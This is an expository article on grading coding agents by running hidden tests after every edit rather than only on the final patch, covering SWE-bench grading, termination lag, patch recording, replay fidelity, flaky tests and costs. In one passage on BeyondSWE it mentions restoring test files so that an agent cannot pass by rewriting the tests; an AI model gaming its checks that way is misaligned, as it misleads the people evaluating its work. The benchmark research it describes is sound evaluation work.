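# Testing a coding agent's work after every edit, compared with grading only its final patch

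## How coding agents are graded, and what testing after every edit adds

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software through tools. A program around the model, called the scaffold, gives it a task, then carries out each command or file edit the model requests and returns the output, until the model submits its work or a budget runs out. An action and its result make up a step, and the sequence of steps on one task is a run, or trajectory. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of programming tasks with automatic tests. They usually run the tests once, on the code the agent submits. In several studies from 2026, researchers instead ran the same tests on the code after each edit, to find out when a solution appeared and what happened to it afterward.

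### The task and the grading rule

Most of this research uses SWE-bench or one of its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept 2,294. The maintainers had accepted each of these, and each resolved a reported issue and added or altered tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. The agent receives the issue, usually a bug report or feature request of around 200 words, and the project's code as it stood before the human fix. It has to find the right place to edit in a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. The human fix edits about 33 lines on average.

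Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which explains how the research group runs the benchmark, describes a simple version of the loop. The model takes one action, sees the output and gets a reminder of how many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) it has left. It has a shell for running commands and tools for editing files, but no network access. Epoch AI also deletes the project's later history from the container because that history includes the human fix. The agent decides how to proceed within those limits. It typically searches for the functions the issue mentions, reads them, perhaps writes a script that reproduces the bug, edits the source, runs some tests and edits again. At the end it submits a patch, the set of line changes that turns the original repository into the edited one.

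OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for fairness, gives a simple example. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because it read a variable before giving it a value. The human fix came with a test that checks that kernS returns the expected expression for that input. The agent reads the bug report but never sees the test.

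A test like this one, which fails on the original code and must pass after the fix, is called a fail-to-pass test. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the human fix, and they check that a patch hasn't broken unrelated functions. SWE-bench tasks have an average of 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass, but a few very large tasks raise both averages. Only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test.

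*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a survey, defines the grading rule formally. Let T be the union of a task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. A patch resolves the task if it applies to the repository without error and every test in T passes. The agent's score is the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks it resolves. A patch that fails one test out of 120 therefore scores the same as an empty submission. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that partial fixes, fixes that break something else and runs that yield no valid patch all count as failures under this protocol. An appendix to the SWE-bench paper has finer labels, including Partially Resolved, Breaking Resolved and No-Op, but they don't affect the headline score.

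Under this rule, the best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original tasks. By February 2026, the best result on the screened subset had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting the score because of faulty tests and leaked solutions.

### What the final grade leaves out

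In a hypothetical example, two runs attempt the same task, which has two fail-to-pass tests and 50 pass-to-pass tests. Each agent makes three edits and then submits. In Run A, the agent never finds the cause of the bug, and both fail-to-pass tests fail throughout. In Run B, the agent fixes half of the problem with its first edit and the rest with its second. With its third, it rewrites the function to tidy it up and loses the fix.

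| Tests passed (fail-to-pass; pass-to-pass) | After edit 1 | After edit 2 | After edit 3, submitted | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 of 2; 50 of 50 | 0 of 2; 50 of 50 | 0 of 2; 50 of 50 | Fail |
| Run B | 1 of 2; 50 of 50 | 2 of 2; 50 of 50 | 0 of 2; 50 of 50 | Fail |

Final-outcome grading uses only the last patch. Here the two runs' last patches have identical results, so even a finer scale would not separate them. Step-level scoring runs the hidden tests on every intermediate patch, which is the difference between the original repository and its state after a given edit. Researchers save these patches during the run or reconstruct them from its log. The results fill in the middle columns of the table, where we can see that the agent in Run A needed help finding the bug, while the agent in Run B had already fixed it and needed only to stop editing.

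A passing patch is one that passes all the required tests. Many papers call such a patch correct, which is a stronger claim than tests can support. A patch's pass rate is the fraction of hidden tests it passes, so it can show partial success, while the official rule only records pass or fail. However, a high pass rate may not reflect the agent's work. In the example, the untouched repository already passes 50 of 52 tests, a pass rate of 96%.

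Real agents have produced runs like Run B. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found five failed runs in which the agent wrote a patch identical to the human reference fix and later destroyed it. All five lost patches passed when submitted to the official tests. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested every distinct intermediate patch from five models. They found that 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a passing patch ended with a failing one, depending on the model and the benchmark. At those rates, recovering every lost patch would raise the resolve rate by a few percentage points at most.

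A final grade can also miss differences between successful runs. Cim and colleagues give the example of two agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits at once, while the other spends 40 more steps rerunning tests, inspecting related code and reviewing its changes, yet both get full credit. The researchers measure this difference as termination lag, TL = S − F, where S is the last step of the run and F is the first step whose patch passes the hidden tests. They argue that a single final grade mixes up the ability to write a fix with the ability to recognise that the fix is complete.

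### Measurement, feedback and self-tests

Running tests after every edit can mean quite different things, depending on who runs them and who learns the result.

Cim and colleagues use the hidden tests only for measurement. They run them in separate containers after the agent's run is over, so the agent learns nothing from them and behaves exactly as it would under final-outcome grading. Tests can also be run for measurement while the agent is still working, provided that it doesn't see the results. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent handles a chain of 20 requests on one repository, a separate grader runs the hidden tests after each submission. The results are deliberately hidden from the agent so that the benchmark also measures how well the agent judges its own work.

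When the agent can see the results, the same tests become feedback. Commit0, a benchmark in which agents build whole software libraries, lets agents run the tests that decide their score. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) excludes Commit0 because an agent with access to those tests does not have to decide for itself when its program is complete.

Researchers have studied similar feedback for human programmers. Saff and Ernst (2003), in *Reducing wasted development time via continuous testing*, estimated that programmers wasted 10–15% of development time by discovering errors late and stopping to run tests. They proposed running the tests continuously in the background as the programmer types. Saff and Ernst (2004), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Continuous Testing During Development*, tested this in a controlled experiment with 22 students.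 Students with continuous testing completed 78% of their assignments correctly, compared with 50% for students who were only notified automatically of compilation errors and 27% for those with neither. Hours worked did not differ significantly. The groups were small, and one student complained that the constant results encouraged quick fixes instead of a search for the underlying fault.

Self-tests are tests the agent chooses to run, whether it writes them itself or finds them in the repository. On SWE-bench they are the only test results the agent sees, and on any benchmark they can mislead it. Lyu and colleagues had agents rebuild entire programs from documentation and a runnable copy of the original, and scored a snapshot of the code against hidden tests every five minutes. On one hard task, a database schema tool called atlas, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped once its own checks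 passed, when its code passed 47% of the hidden tests. The figure rose to 75% when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to probe the original program before writing anything and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without that sentence. These results come from a single task, but they show that code can pass an agent's own tests and still fail many of the hidden ones.

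The distinction also matters when interpreting termination lag. An agent that keeps testing for 40 steps after its first passing patch lacks the researchers' knowledge that the patch passes, and Cim and colleagues accept that some of this checking is necessary. How much is wasted depends on what the agent could have inferred from the evidence it had at the time.

### The arguments for each way of grading

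Much of the case for grading final outcomes is that a task can have many good solutions. Jimenez and colleagues count it as an advantage of SWE-bench that a model's fix can be quite unlike the human one, because the tests check only what the code does. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) applies the same argument to the steps an agent takes. It warns that evaluation designers have an instinct to check for particular tool calls in a particular order, and that such checks break when an agent finds a valid approach nobody foresaw. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct path.

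Grading the final patch also makes it easier to compare different systems. Those that compete on SWE-bench range from simple agent loops to pipelines that retrieve relevant code and ones that generate several attempts and review them. They define a step differently, but all of them end in a patch, which is also what a user would receive. Final-outcome grading also takes less computation. Lyu and colleagues had to drop two tasks with over 14,000 tests each, because scoring every snapshot was unreliable for one and impractically slow for the other.

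Anthropic's guide is less opposed to step-level scoring than the quoted advice might suggest. It also recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, says that grading the transcript is often useful once outcome tests are in place, and urges developers to read transcripts to learn whether the agent or the grader caused a failure. The guide objects to requiring a particular sequence of actions, which step-level scoring doesn't do. The agent in Run B could have reached its passing patch by any route; step-level scoring just grades the code more often. Part of the objection still applies, though. A competent programmer may break ten tests halfway through a restructuring and fix them all by the end, and a score that penalised every drop in passing tests would punish sound work.

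Critics of final-outcome grading say that it gives equal credit to passing runs of different quality. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, consider the pass-or-fail signal useful for measuring capability but insufficient for evaluating behaviour. They examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known successful routes and scored every run on how well it matched the map and how coherently it moved from exploring to editing to verifying. They classed 10.7% of the passing runs as Lucky Passes, in which the agent had retried blindly, gone through cycles of regressions or skipped verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models, and ranking by quality instead of pass rate moved some models by as many as five places. The researchers point out that developers who train new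 models on passing runs are also training them on Lucky Passes.

The exact percentage deserves some caution because it depends on a cutoff that Sahoo and colleagues set for one score, using a pilot set, and then applied to another. Their method also rewards runs that resemble earlier successful ones, so Anthropic's objection to grading the path an agent takes applies more strongly to it than to tests on intermediate patches.

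A more technical criticism is that a final outcome may not show which steps deserve credit. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), a study of how agents find the files that need changing, argues that an outcome measure can be formally adequate and still "empirically useless". If an agent nearly always succeeds at a task with a single target file, no step measurably changes a yes-or-no outcome, so the analysis can't credit any of them. The study compared six outcome measures by their sensitivity to a deliberate intervention, computed as the size of the effect divided by its standard deviation. Recall, the fraction of the needed files that the agent found, scored 2.505, and binary success scored 1.643. Even with recall, 22.9% of cases remained degenerate in this way.

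Finding a file is very different from repairing it, so those numbers do not transfer directly to tests on code, but the underlying difficulty does. When an agent resolves a task on every attempt, or on none, its final grades do not show which edit mattered. Test results after each edit can identify the decisive edit in successful runs. In failed runs, they help only if some edit changes at least one test result, and most SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

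## Recording and testing every intermediate patch

A benchmark normally keeps only the patch the agent submits, so to score each step, researchers first recover the earlier versions of the code. They then discard duplicates and run the hidden tests on the rest.

### Finding the edits

Some scaffolds give the model an editing tool, so each edit appears in the log as a call to that tool. Others give it only a shell, where the same edit might be a text-substitution command or a short Python script. Agents also write many files that are not part of their solution, such as scripts that reproduce the bug.

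Lyu and colleagues count a tool call as an edit if it writes a product file, meaning a source file or the script that builds the program. Writing tests, probes (throwaway scripts for trying something out) or anything in the temporary directory /tmp doesn't count. A call counts as a test if it runs the agent's program, the agent's tests or the original program that the agent has to rebuild. If one call does both, they treat it as an edit followed by a test.

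Such a rule needs some way to recognise test files. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a study of 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, classes a Python file as a test if its name starts with "test" or ends with "_test.py" or "tests.py". This filename check is easy to apply consistently, but it can misclassify files. Django, the web framework behind many SWE-bench tasks, has a file called testcases.py in its own source code, which the check would class as a test. The check would also miss a test script called check_bug.py.

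Comparing the repository before and after each step is a safer way to detect edits than reading the commands. If the difference from the original code hasn't changed, the step was not an edit. Researchers then need file rules only to decide which differences matter. For example, a new scratch script changes the patch but rarely affects the hidden tests, so without a filter it would trigger another test run, usually with the same result.

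### Saving a patch after each step

Cim and colleagues save patches during the run by placing a logging proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agent and the model. When the agent sends the model a new request, its previous action has finished and it is waiting for a reply, so the proxy saves the current patch before passing the request on.

Cim and colleagues compute each patch with Git, the version-control program that SWE-bench projects use, by comparing the current files with the base commit, the version of the code the agent started from. Programmers usually include a new file in a patch by adding it to Git's index, or staging area, which lists the changes marked for the next commit. Doing that in the agent's own repository would change what the agent sees when it checks Git's status, so they build each patch with a separate, temporary index.

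Replay works on runs that have already finished. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. For many of these runs, they went back to the base commit, reran the recorded commands in order, and saved the patch after each one. Replay needs no change to the scaffold and no new model calls. However, a command may behave differently the second time. In their newer runs, the researchers saved the patches during the run.

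For runs that last hours, Lyu and colleagues save the code every five minutes in ordinary runs and every ten in extended ones. This limits the number of versions to test, but a snapshot may contain a half-finished change. A version that fails to build scores 0. In one extended run, the code passed 747 tests after two and a half hours but scored 0 at the end because the last snapshot didn't build.

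Saving after every edit has the same problem. An agent that renames a function in four files leaves the program broken until it has edited all four.

### Running the hidden tests

Yang and colleagues grade an intermediate patch much as SWE-bench grades a final one. They apply the patch to the original repository and restore any test files that the benchmark is about to change. Then they add the benchmark's tests and run the task's test command. A parser reads the log and records the result of each fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. The official software described in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* does this in Docker containers, isolated environments started from a stored image of the files and libraries a task needs.

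The tests should run in a fresh container, not in the agent's own workspace. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks spanning several repositories, does this so that leftover cached files and altered settings can't affect the score. It also restores every test file to its original state so that an agent can't pass by rewriting the tests.

Agents may also edit a test file that the hidden tests modify. If the benchmark stores its tests as line changes, those changes may no longer apply to the edited file. The evaluation software in *WideSWE* (2026), another multi-repository benchmark, can build the hidden version of the file from a clean copy of the repository and then place the whole file in the test environment. Without a safeguard like this, an agent that adds a harmless test halfway through a run could appear to have broken a working solution.

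As long as the agent never sees the test results, a single run gives both the step-level scores and the usual final grade, and the two can be compared directly.

### The lag measures and a worked example

Once researchers have tested every patch, they can calculate the termination lag, S − F, where F is the first step with a passing patch and S is the last step of the run. The normalized termination lag, (S − F)/S, is the share of the run that came after the first passing patch. Neither measure is defined for a run that never produces a passing patch. Cim and colleagues report lag only for runs that end with a passing patch, so their figures leave out runs in which the agent produced a passing patch but ended with a failing one.

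Suppose a hypothetical run takes 12 steps on a task with 3 fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests. These test counts are fairly typical, since the 16,550 training tasks in *SWE-World* (2026) average 1.98 fail-to-pass tests and 42.11 pass-to-pass tests.

| Step | Agent's action | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Verdict | Test run needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Reads code, reproduces the bug | – | – | No patch yet | No |
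| 4 | First edit | 1 of 3 | 40 of 40 | Fail | Yes |
| 5 | Runs its own tests | 1 of 3 | 40 of 40 | Fail | No, same patch |
| 6 | Second edit | 3 of 3 | 40 of 40 | Pass | Yes |
| 7–8 | Runs its own tests, reads related code | 3 of 3 | 40 of 40 | Pass | No, same patch |
| 9 | Third edit | 3 of 3 | 38 of 40 | Fail | Yes |
| 10 | Runs more tests | 3 of 3 | 38 of 40 | Fail | No, same patch |
| 11 | Restores the code from step 6 | 3 of 3 | 40 of 40 | Pass | No, tested at step 6 |
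| 12 | Submits | 3 of 3 | 40 of 40 | Pass | No, same patch |

Here F = 6 and S = 12, so the termination lag is 6 steps and the normalized lag is 0.5. The agent made four edits but produced only three distinct patches, because the fourth edit restored an earlier version. Step-level scoring therefore runs the test suite three times, while final-outcome grading runs it once. Testing after every step from step 4 onward, without checking for duplicates, would take nine runs.

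The example also shows why it helps to report the two kinds of test separately. The patches at steps 4 and 9 both pass 41 of 43 tests. But at step 4 the agent has fixed only part of the bug, while at step 9 it has fixed all of it and broken something else.

During the lag of 6 steps, the agent also spent some steps checking a patch that already passed and the rest breaking the patch and repairing it. Only the verdicts on each intermediate patch can separate the two.

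Counting steps also understates how much late work costs. The scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so requests get longer as the run goes on. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the cost of a run up to a given step by adding up, over all requests so far:

(P − H) + c × H + p × O

P is the number of tokens in the request, H is the number of those tokens the server still has cached from earlier requests, and O is the number of tokens the model writes in reply. The prices c and p are relative to the price of an ordinary input token. The researchers set p to 4 and test two values of c, 0.1, which gives cached tokens a 90% discount, and 1, which gives no discount.

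Suppose the first request in the 12-step run has 1,000 tokens and each later request adds 1,000 more. Suppose also that only the new tokens are uncached and each reply has 200 tokens. With the discount, the first six steps cost 12,300 units and the whole run costs 28,200, so 56% of the cost and 50% of the steps come after the first passing patch. Without the discount, the cost share rises to 71%.

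### How faithful replay is

Errors in a replay can be hard to notice. A script may pick a different random example, or a command that barely finished within its time limit in the original run may time out in the replay. The files can then differ from that step onward, and the hidden tests would run on code that the agent never wrote.

Yang and colleagues compared the last patch they had recovered with the last patch in the original record. The two matched in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, and the researchers excluded the other three. The total includes runs whose patches they had saved live, so the match rate doesn't measure replay alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not verify the intermediate states, which step-level scoring depends on. For example, if a replay goes wrong at step 8 and the agent rewrites the same file at step 15, the final patches can still match.

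Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, needed a stricter check because they restart agents from the middle of recorded runs. After replaying each step, they compared four things with the original run: the command's output, its return code (a number that reports success or failure), the set of changed files, and Git's account of the changes. Before the first agent run, they wrote 26 rules for masking values that naturally vary, such as timestamps, durations and memory addresses. If anything else differed, they dropped the run. They reconstructed 70 of 94 runs (74%), and 72% with a second, weaker model.

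Most of the gap between the two studies comes from what they compared. In 22 of Shen and colleagues' 24 failures, the first mismatch was in the text a command printed. Of the other two, one began with a difference in the changed files and one with a different return code. The printed text was nondeterministic, meaning that it changes from run to run even when the command and the code stay the same. It included random tokens, names of database savepoints, output from Git's stash command, or the contents of a data structure with no fixed order, such as a Python set.

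Such differences are a serious problem when restarting an agent, because the model has read the original output and may refer to it. They matter much less for scoring patches, since the source code could still be identical. Some of the 24 rejected runs would therefore probably have been good enough for step-level scoring. We can't determine how many from the study, because each replay ended at the first mismatch, at a median of step 17, and the files might have diverged later.

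Dropping runs that fail to replay can also skew the sample. Shen and colleagues could replay 18 of 20 runs that had reached the step limit, but only 12 of 20 longer runs that had ended in a submission. To limit the bias, they replaced some of the lost runs with others of similar length that had ended in the same way. Saving patches live avoids most of these problems, so it is the better choice for new experiments, while replay is mainly useful for logs that already exist.

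### Flaky tests and unreliable environments

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or a network connection. Step-level scoring is more exposed to flaky tests than final-outcome grading because it tests every distinct patch instead of only the last one. If a suite returns the wrong verdict 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, a run with ten distinct patches has a 9.6% chance of at least one wrong verdict. In the worked example, a false failure after step 6 would look like a broken solution, and a false pass at step 4 would make F too early.

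Reusing the verdict for identical patches prevents some of this, since the same code can't then appear to break and recover. But a wrong verdict is then repeated wherever the patch recurs. Shen and colleagues therefore regraded some patches and found no disagreements in 46 repeats. This is reassuring, although a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6% with 95% confidence.

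In a larger check, Yang and colleagues compared verdicts from their own test environment with those from the official software on identical patches, in four batches. The two agreed on 305 of 305, 430 of 430 and 1,522 of 1,523 patches in three of the batches. In the fourth, they agreed on 554 of 564, a disagreement rate of 1.8%. These figures count disagreements caused by flaky tests together with those caused by differences between the two environments.

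Researchers can remove much of the noise before any agent starts work. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of tasks in many programming languages, runs each candidate task three times and keeps it only if every test gives the same result each time. Researchers can also check that the human fix passes. In Yang and colleagues' environments, it passed on 293 of 304 tasks from Django and SymPy, but on only 78 of 106 from seven other projects. Most of those failures came from Requests, a library for web requests whose tests need network access. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Typical causes include network access and incompatible library versions.

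A test run that crashes or never finishes is different from one that fails. Yang and colleagues repeated runs that had failed for technical reasons and treated missing official reports as unknown. Counting either as test failures could have made a full disk or a lost connection look like an agent breaking its own code.

### Which changes count as the patch

Yang and colleagues also found a scoring error caused by how they recorded each patch. They had used Git's ordinary diff command, which compares the current files with the index. When an agent stages an edit, the index contains that edit too, so the two match and the diff is empty, even though the fix is still in the repository.

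They corrected this by replaying the affected runs and comparing the files with the base commit instead. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a passing patch before and after the correction. All runs used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a shell.

| Model and tasks | Staged changes left out | After correction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 178 tasks used to design the study | 64.9% | 65.7% | 0.8 |
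| Qwen3.6-27B, 115 new tasks from the same projects | 73.9% | 75.2% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 78 tasks from seven other projects | 64.1% | 67.3% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 115 tasks | 71.7% | 75.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 115 tasks | 46.5% | 52.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 115 tasks | 35.8% | 42.8% | 7.0 |

Errors of this size can change how models compare, and they especially distort step-level scores. For example, an agent may reach a passing patch at step 20 and stage it at step 30, just before submitting. The record then shows a working solution followed by an empty patch, as if the agent had deleted its fix. In one set of runs, submitting an earlier patch that had passed the agent's own tests seemed to raise the resolve rate by 1.3 points before the correction, but the gain was only 0.3 points afterward.

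The researchers had compared their scores with those from the official software, but this didn't reveal the mistake because they had given both systems the same incomplete patches. Two graders that judge patches alike will agree on a patch even when it leaves out some of what the agent did.

The corrected version still leaves out newly created files, so a fix that depends on a new module would fail. It also changes a patch only when the original diff was empty, so an agent that staged half of its edits still loses that half. A diff against the base commit that included new source files would solve both problems, though it would need a rule for excluding scratch files.

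There is also a case for grading the patch file the agent submits, since a badly written file is a real failure for someone who needs to use it. Mini-SWE-agent's official procedure has the agent write this file itself, and the benchmark grades it. When Yang and colleagues used these files where they could, Qwen3.6-27B's resolve rate fell by 6.1 points on one set of tasks and rose by 2.6 on another. Many of the files didn't apply to the repository, although the official software's more forgiving method could apply about half of those. A badly written file is weak evidence of whether the code worked. The file also doesn't exist until the end of a run, so researchers have to take intermediate patches from the repository. If they take the final patch from the agent's file, the score can change at the last step even when the code doesn't.

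### The computing cost

For a set of N runs, the extra work of step-level scoring is easy to estimate:

computing time = N × (d × t + r)

Here d is the average number of distinct patches per run, t is the time to test one patch, and r is the time to replay a run, which is zero if the researchers saved the patches live. Final-outcome grading takes N × t. Researchers also need storage for images, patches and logs.

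SWE-bench gives typical times for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, that can be used to estimate t. A 16-core machine testing 12 patches at once takes about 15 minutes to grade all 300 tasks if every task's image is already on disk, and about 30 minutes if only the shared parts are. Each of the 12 parallel processes therefore takes about 36 to 72 seconds per patch. These estimates date from June 2024 or earlier.

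If each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified takes about as long, grading one final patch per task would take 25 minutes at the faster rate, and grading three distinct patches per run would take 75 minutes. The true value of d is less certain. Cim and colleagues found an average of 1.3 to 3.6 distinct patches up to and including the first passing one, depending on the model and benchmark. Later edits add to that count, which also excludes runs that never reached a passing patch.

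Producing the runs usually takes longer than testing them. On the Vals AI leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified (September 2026), the top entry, Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, averaged 9 minutes 37 seconds and $1.29 per task. Testing three patches at 36 seconds each adds less than two minutes and no model calls. Epoch AI has run all of SWE-bench Verified on one 32-core machine in 62 to 73 minutes, including the models' working time, so grading the 500 final patches took at most 73 minutes.

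Even so, testing can delay a large study. It became the bottleneck for Yang and colleagues, so they began testing only the patches that their main comparisons needed, including each run's final patch, and left the others until later. Four of their eight models still had some unscored intermediate patches when they published.

Storage depends mostly on the Docker images. SWE-bench estimates about 100 GB for the shared parts and about 2,000 GB if users keep an image for every task in the full benchmark. Epoch AI calculated that the full set occupies only 684 GiB, because Docker stores shared parts once. Epoch AI then reduced the full set to 67 GiB, and the SWE-bench Verified images from 189 to 30 GiB, by moving more of the contents into the shared parts. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) reports reducing the SWE-bench Verified images further, to 5 GiB. The patches are small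 text files. Complete copies of the agent's environment take more space, but researchers need them only to restart an agent, as Shen and colleagues did with 1,036 saved states.

The simplest way to reduce testing time is to cache test results. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the patch's text, and looks up whether it has already tested the same patch on the same task. This catches repeats within a run, like step 11 in the example, and between runs. Shen and colleagues ran one model eight times on each of 150 tasks, and the 1,200 submissions contained only 805 unique patches.

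Running fewer tests saves more time but loses information. To find F, a grader can run the fail-to-pass tests first and the others only if those all pass. In the worked example, the patch at step 4 would then need 3 tests instead of 43, but the record would no longer show whether that patch had also broken something. Another option is to run only tests that execute the code the agent changed. This could miss damage in a distant part of the program, and *SWE-rebench V2* always runs a project's full suite to detect such side effects. A reasonable compromise would be to run the smaller selection on most intermediate patches and the full set on the final patch and any other that seems to pass.

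A binary search, which tests the middle patch and then keeps halving the range, isn't safe because it assumes that a solution stays in place once the agent has found it. In the example, if the search tested the patch from step 9, which fails, it would continue only through later steps and return step 11 as the first passing patch.

Keeping the full test logs also lets researchers drop a hidden test they later decide is faulty and recalculate every verdict, including F, without rerunning the tests. Version 5.0.2 of *swebench*, the official SWE-bench software, has a command that regrades saved logs without starting any containers.

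## What recorded runs show about when solutions appear and are lost

Two studies use recorded runs to examine what happens to a solution before the agent submits. Cim and colleagues tested every distinct intermediate patch, while Kim and colleagues compared the agents' edits with the human reference fix and tested only five of those edits. There is little other work of this kind. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) also ran the tests after each action, but they were studying restarts and used only 19 SymPy tasks.

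### When the first passing patch appears

Cim and colleagues ran their core experiments with two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2. Both attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, which cover nine programming languages. The researchers also tested two commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on Verified, and a third open model, Seed-OSS-36B, on the harder SWE-bench Pro. All five models worked in the OpenHands scaffold, and Qwen3-Coder also attempted Verified in mini-SWE-agent. Each model had one attempt per task in each scaffold, with a limit of 100 to 250 steps.

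The percentages in the table use two denominators. "Reached" is all runs in which at least one intermediate patch passed, however the run ended. "Solved" is only the runs whose final patch passed.

| Model and benchmark | First edit already passes (reached) | Median share of steps after first passing patch (solved) | Share of those steps spent on verification (solved) | Patch kept to the end (reached) | Broken, then repaired (reached) | Broken for good (reached) |
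|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 35% | 63% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 37% | 62% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 60% | 59% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 54% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 36% | 55% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 38% | – | 50% | 79% | 17% | 4% |

The paper's abstract describes the first-edit figures as shares of "successful runs", but the body counts every run that reached a passing patch, including those that later lost it. The two groups are nearly the same. Qwen3-Coder solved 219 of the 500 Verified tasks, and only about two more runs reached a passing patch and lost it.

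Neither group includes runs that never produced a passing patch, so the first-edit figures can make the models look more accurate than they are. Qwen3-Coder's 82% on Verified corresponds to about 36% of all its runs, and Laguna's 48% on Multilingual corresponds to about 25%.

For both core models, the first edit passed less often on Multilingual than on Verified, and Seed-OSS had the lowest share on the harder Pro tasks. Difficulty probably explains much of this. Leaked solutions, one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning Verified, may also have raised the Verified figures, since a model that remembers the human fix can write it on the first attempt.

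The first edit often comes late in a run, although the paper's subtitle says that agents "solve early". In Qwen3-Coder's solved runs on Verified, the median first passing patch came at step 30 and the median run ended at step 48. By then, the agent had spent most of the run reading code and reproducing the bug. The commercial models started editing much sooner. GPT-6 Luna made its first edit at a median of step 9, and Claude Haiku 5.5's first passing patch also came at a median of step 9.

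Yang and colleagues tracked the pass rate over time for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, where a typical run lasts about 50 steps. If every run had stopped at step 20, 41% would have been solved, compared with 65% at the end. Adding retrieved evidence to the prompt raised the step-20 rate to 51% but left the final rate at 65%. The evidence helped the agent reach solutions sooner, but grading only the final patch would have shown no effect.

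### What happens to the patch afterward

In the core settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in solved runs came after the first passing patch. Qwen3-Coder took a median of 16 to 18 steps after that patch, and Laguna took 56 to 57. Claude Haiku 5.5 took 10 steps after its first passing patch, or 54% of its run, and GPT-6 Luna took 6. The scaffold made little difference to Qwen3-Coder's share, which was 35% in OpenHands and 37% in mini-SWE-agent, even though the model solved 43.8% of tasks in OpenHands and only 32.4% in mini-SWE-agent.

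Cim and colleagues sorted the later steps by the tool the agent used and the arguments it gave. Verification, which includes running existing tests, writing new ones and building the project, made up 48% to 63% of these steps. Exploration, such as searching files and reviewing changes, made up 15% to 29%. Further source edits made up 2% to 6%, except for Seed-OSS, at 19%. Removing temporary files and submitting made up 6% to 12%.

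Even a few further edits can break a passing patch if the run continues long enough. Over a lag of 56 steps, an edit rate of 6% means about three further edits. Laguna had roughly this lag and edit rate on Multilingual. It broke its passing patch in 39% of the runs that had one, and repaired it in about four-fifths of those cases. Qwen3-Coder made less than one further edit in a typical solved run on Verified, and it kept the passing patch in 96% of runs.

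Some of the breaks that agents later repaired may have been steps in a planned restructuring. Cim and colleagues don't separate these from errors. The runs in which agents repaired a break also end with full credit, so the only measurable loss is the extra work.

Permanent losses are rarer. Going by the percentages in the table, Qwen3-Coder lost about 2 solutions on Verified and 6 on Multilingual, and Laguna lost about 15 and 13. Each count is between 0.4% and 4% of all tasks in the benchmark. With numbers this small and only one run per task, the differences between settings are uncertain. For example, 6 losses in 73 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 17%.

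### Solutions that match the reference fix

Kim and colleagues looked for lost solutions without testing each patch. They collected 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds, on SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in four programming languages. For each run, they recorded which files the agent opened and which functions it read and edited, and compared these with the files and functions changed in the human fix.

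The same study includes an analysis of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a scaffold with special tools for viewing and editing files. In 914 of the 1,607 failures that could be analysed, the agent had found and edited at least half of the functions in the human fix. For the five strongest models, the share was 65% to 69%. Most of these failures therefore happened after the agent had found the right place in the code.

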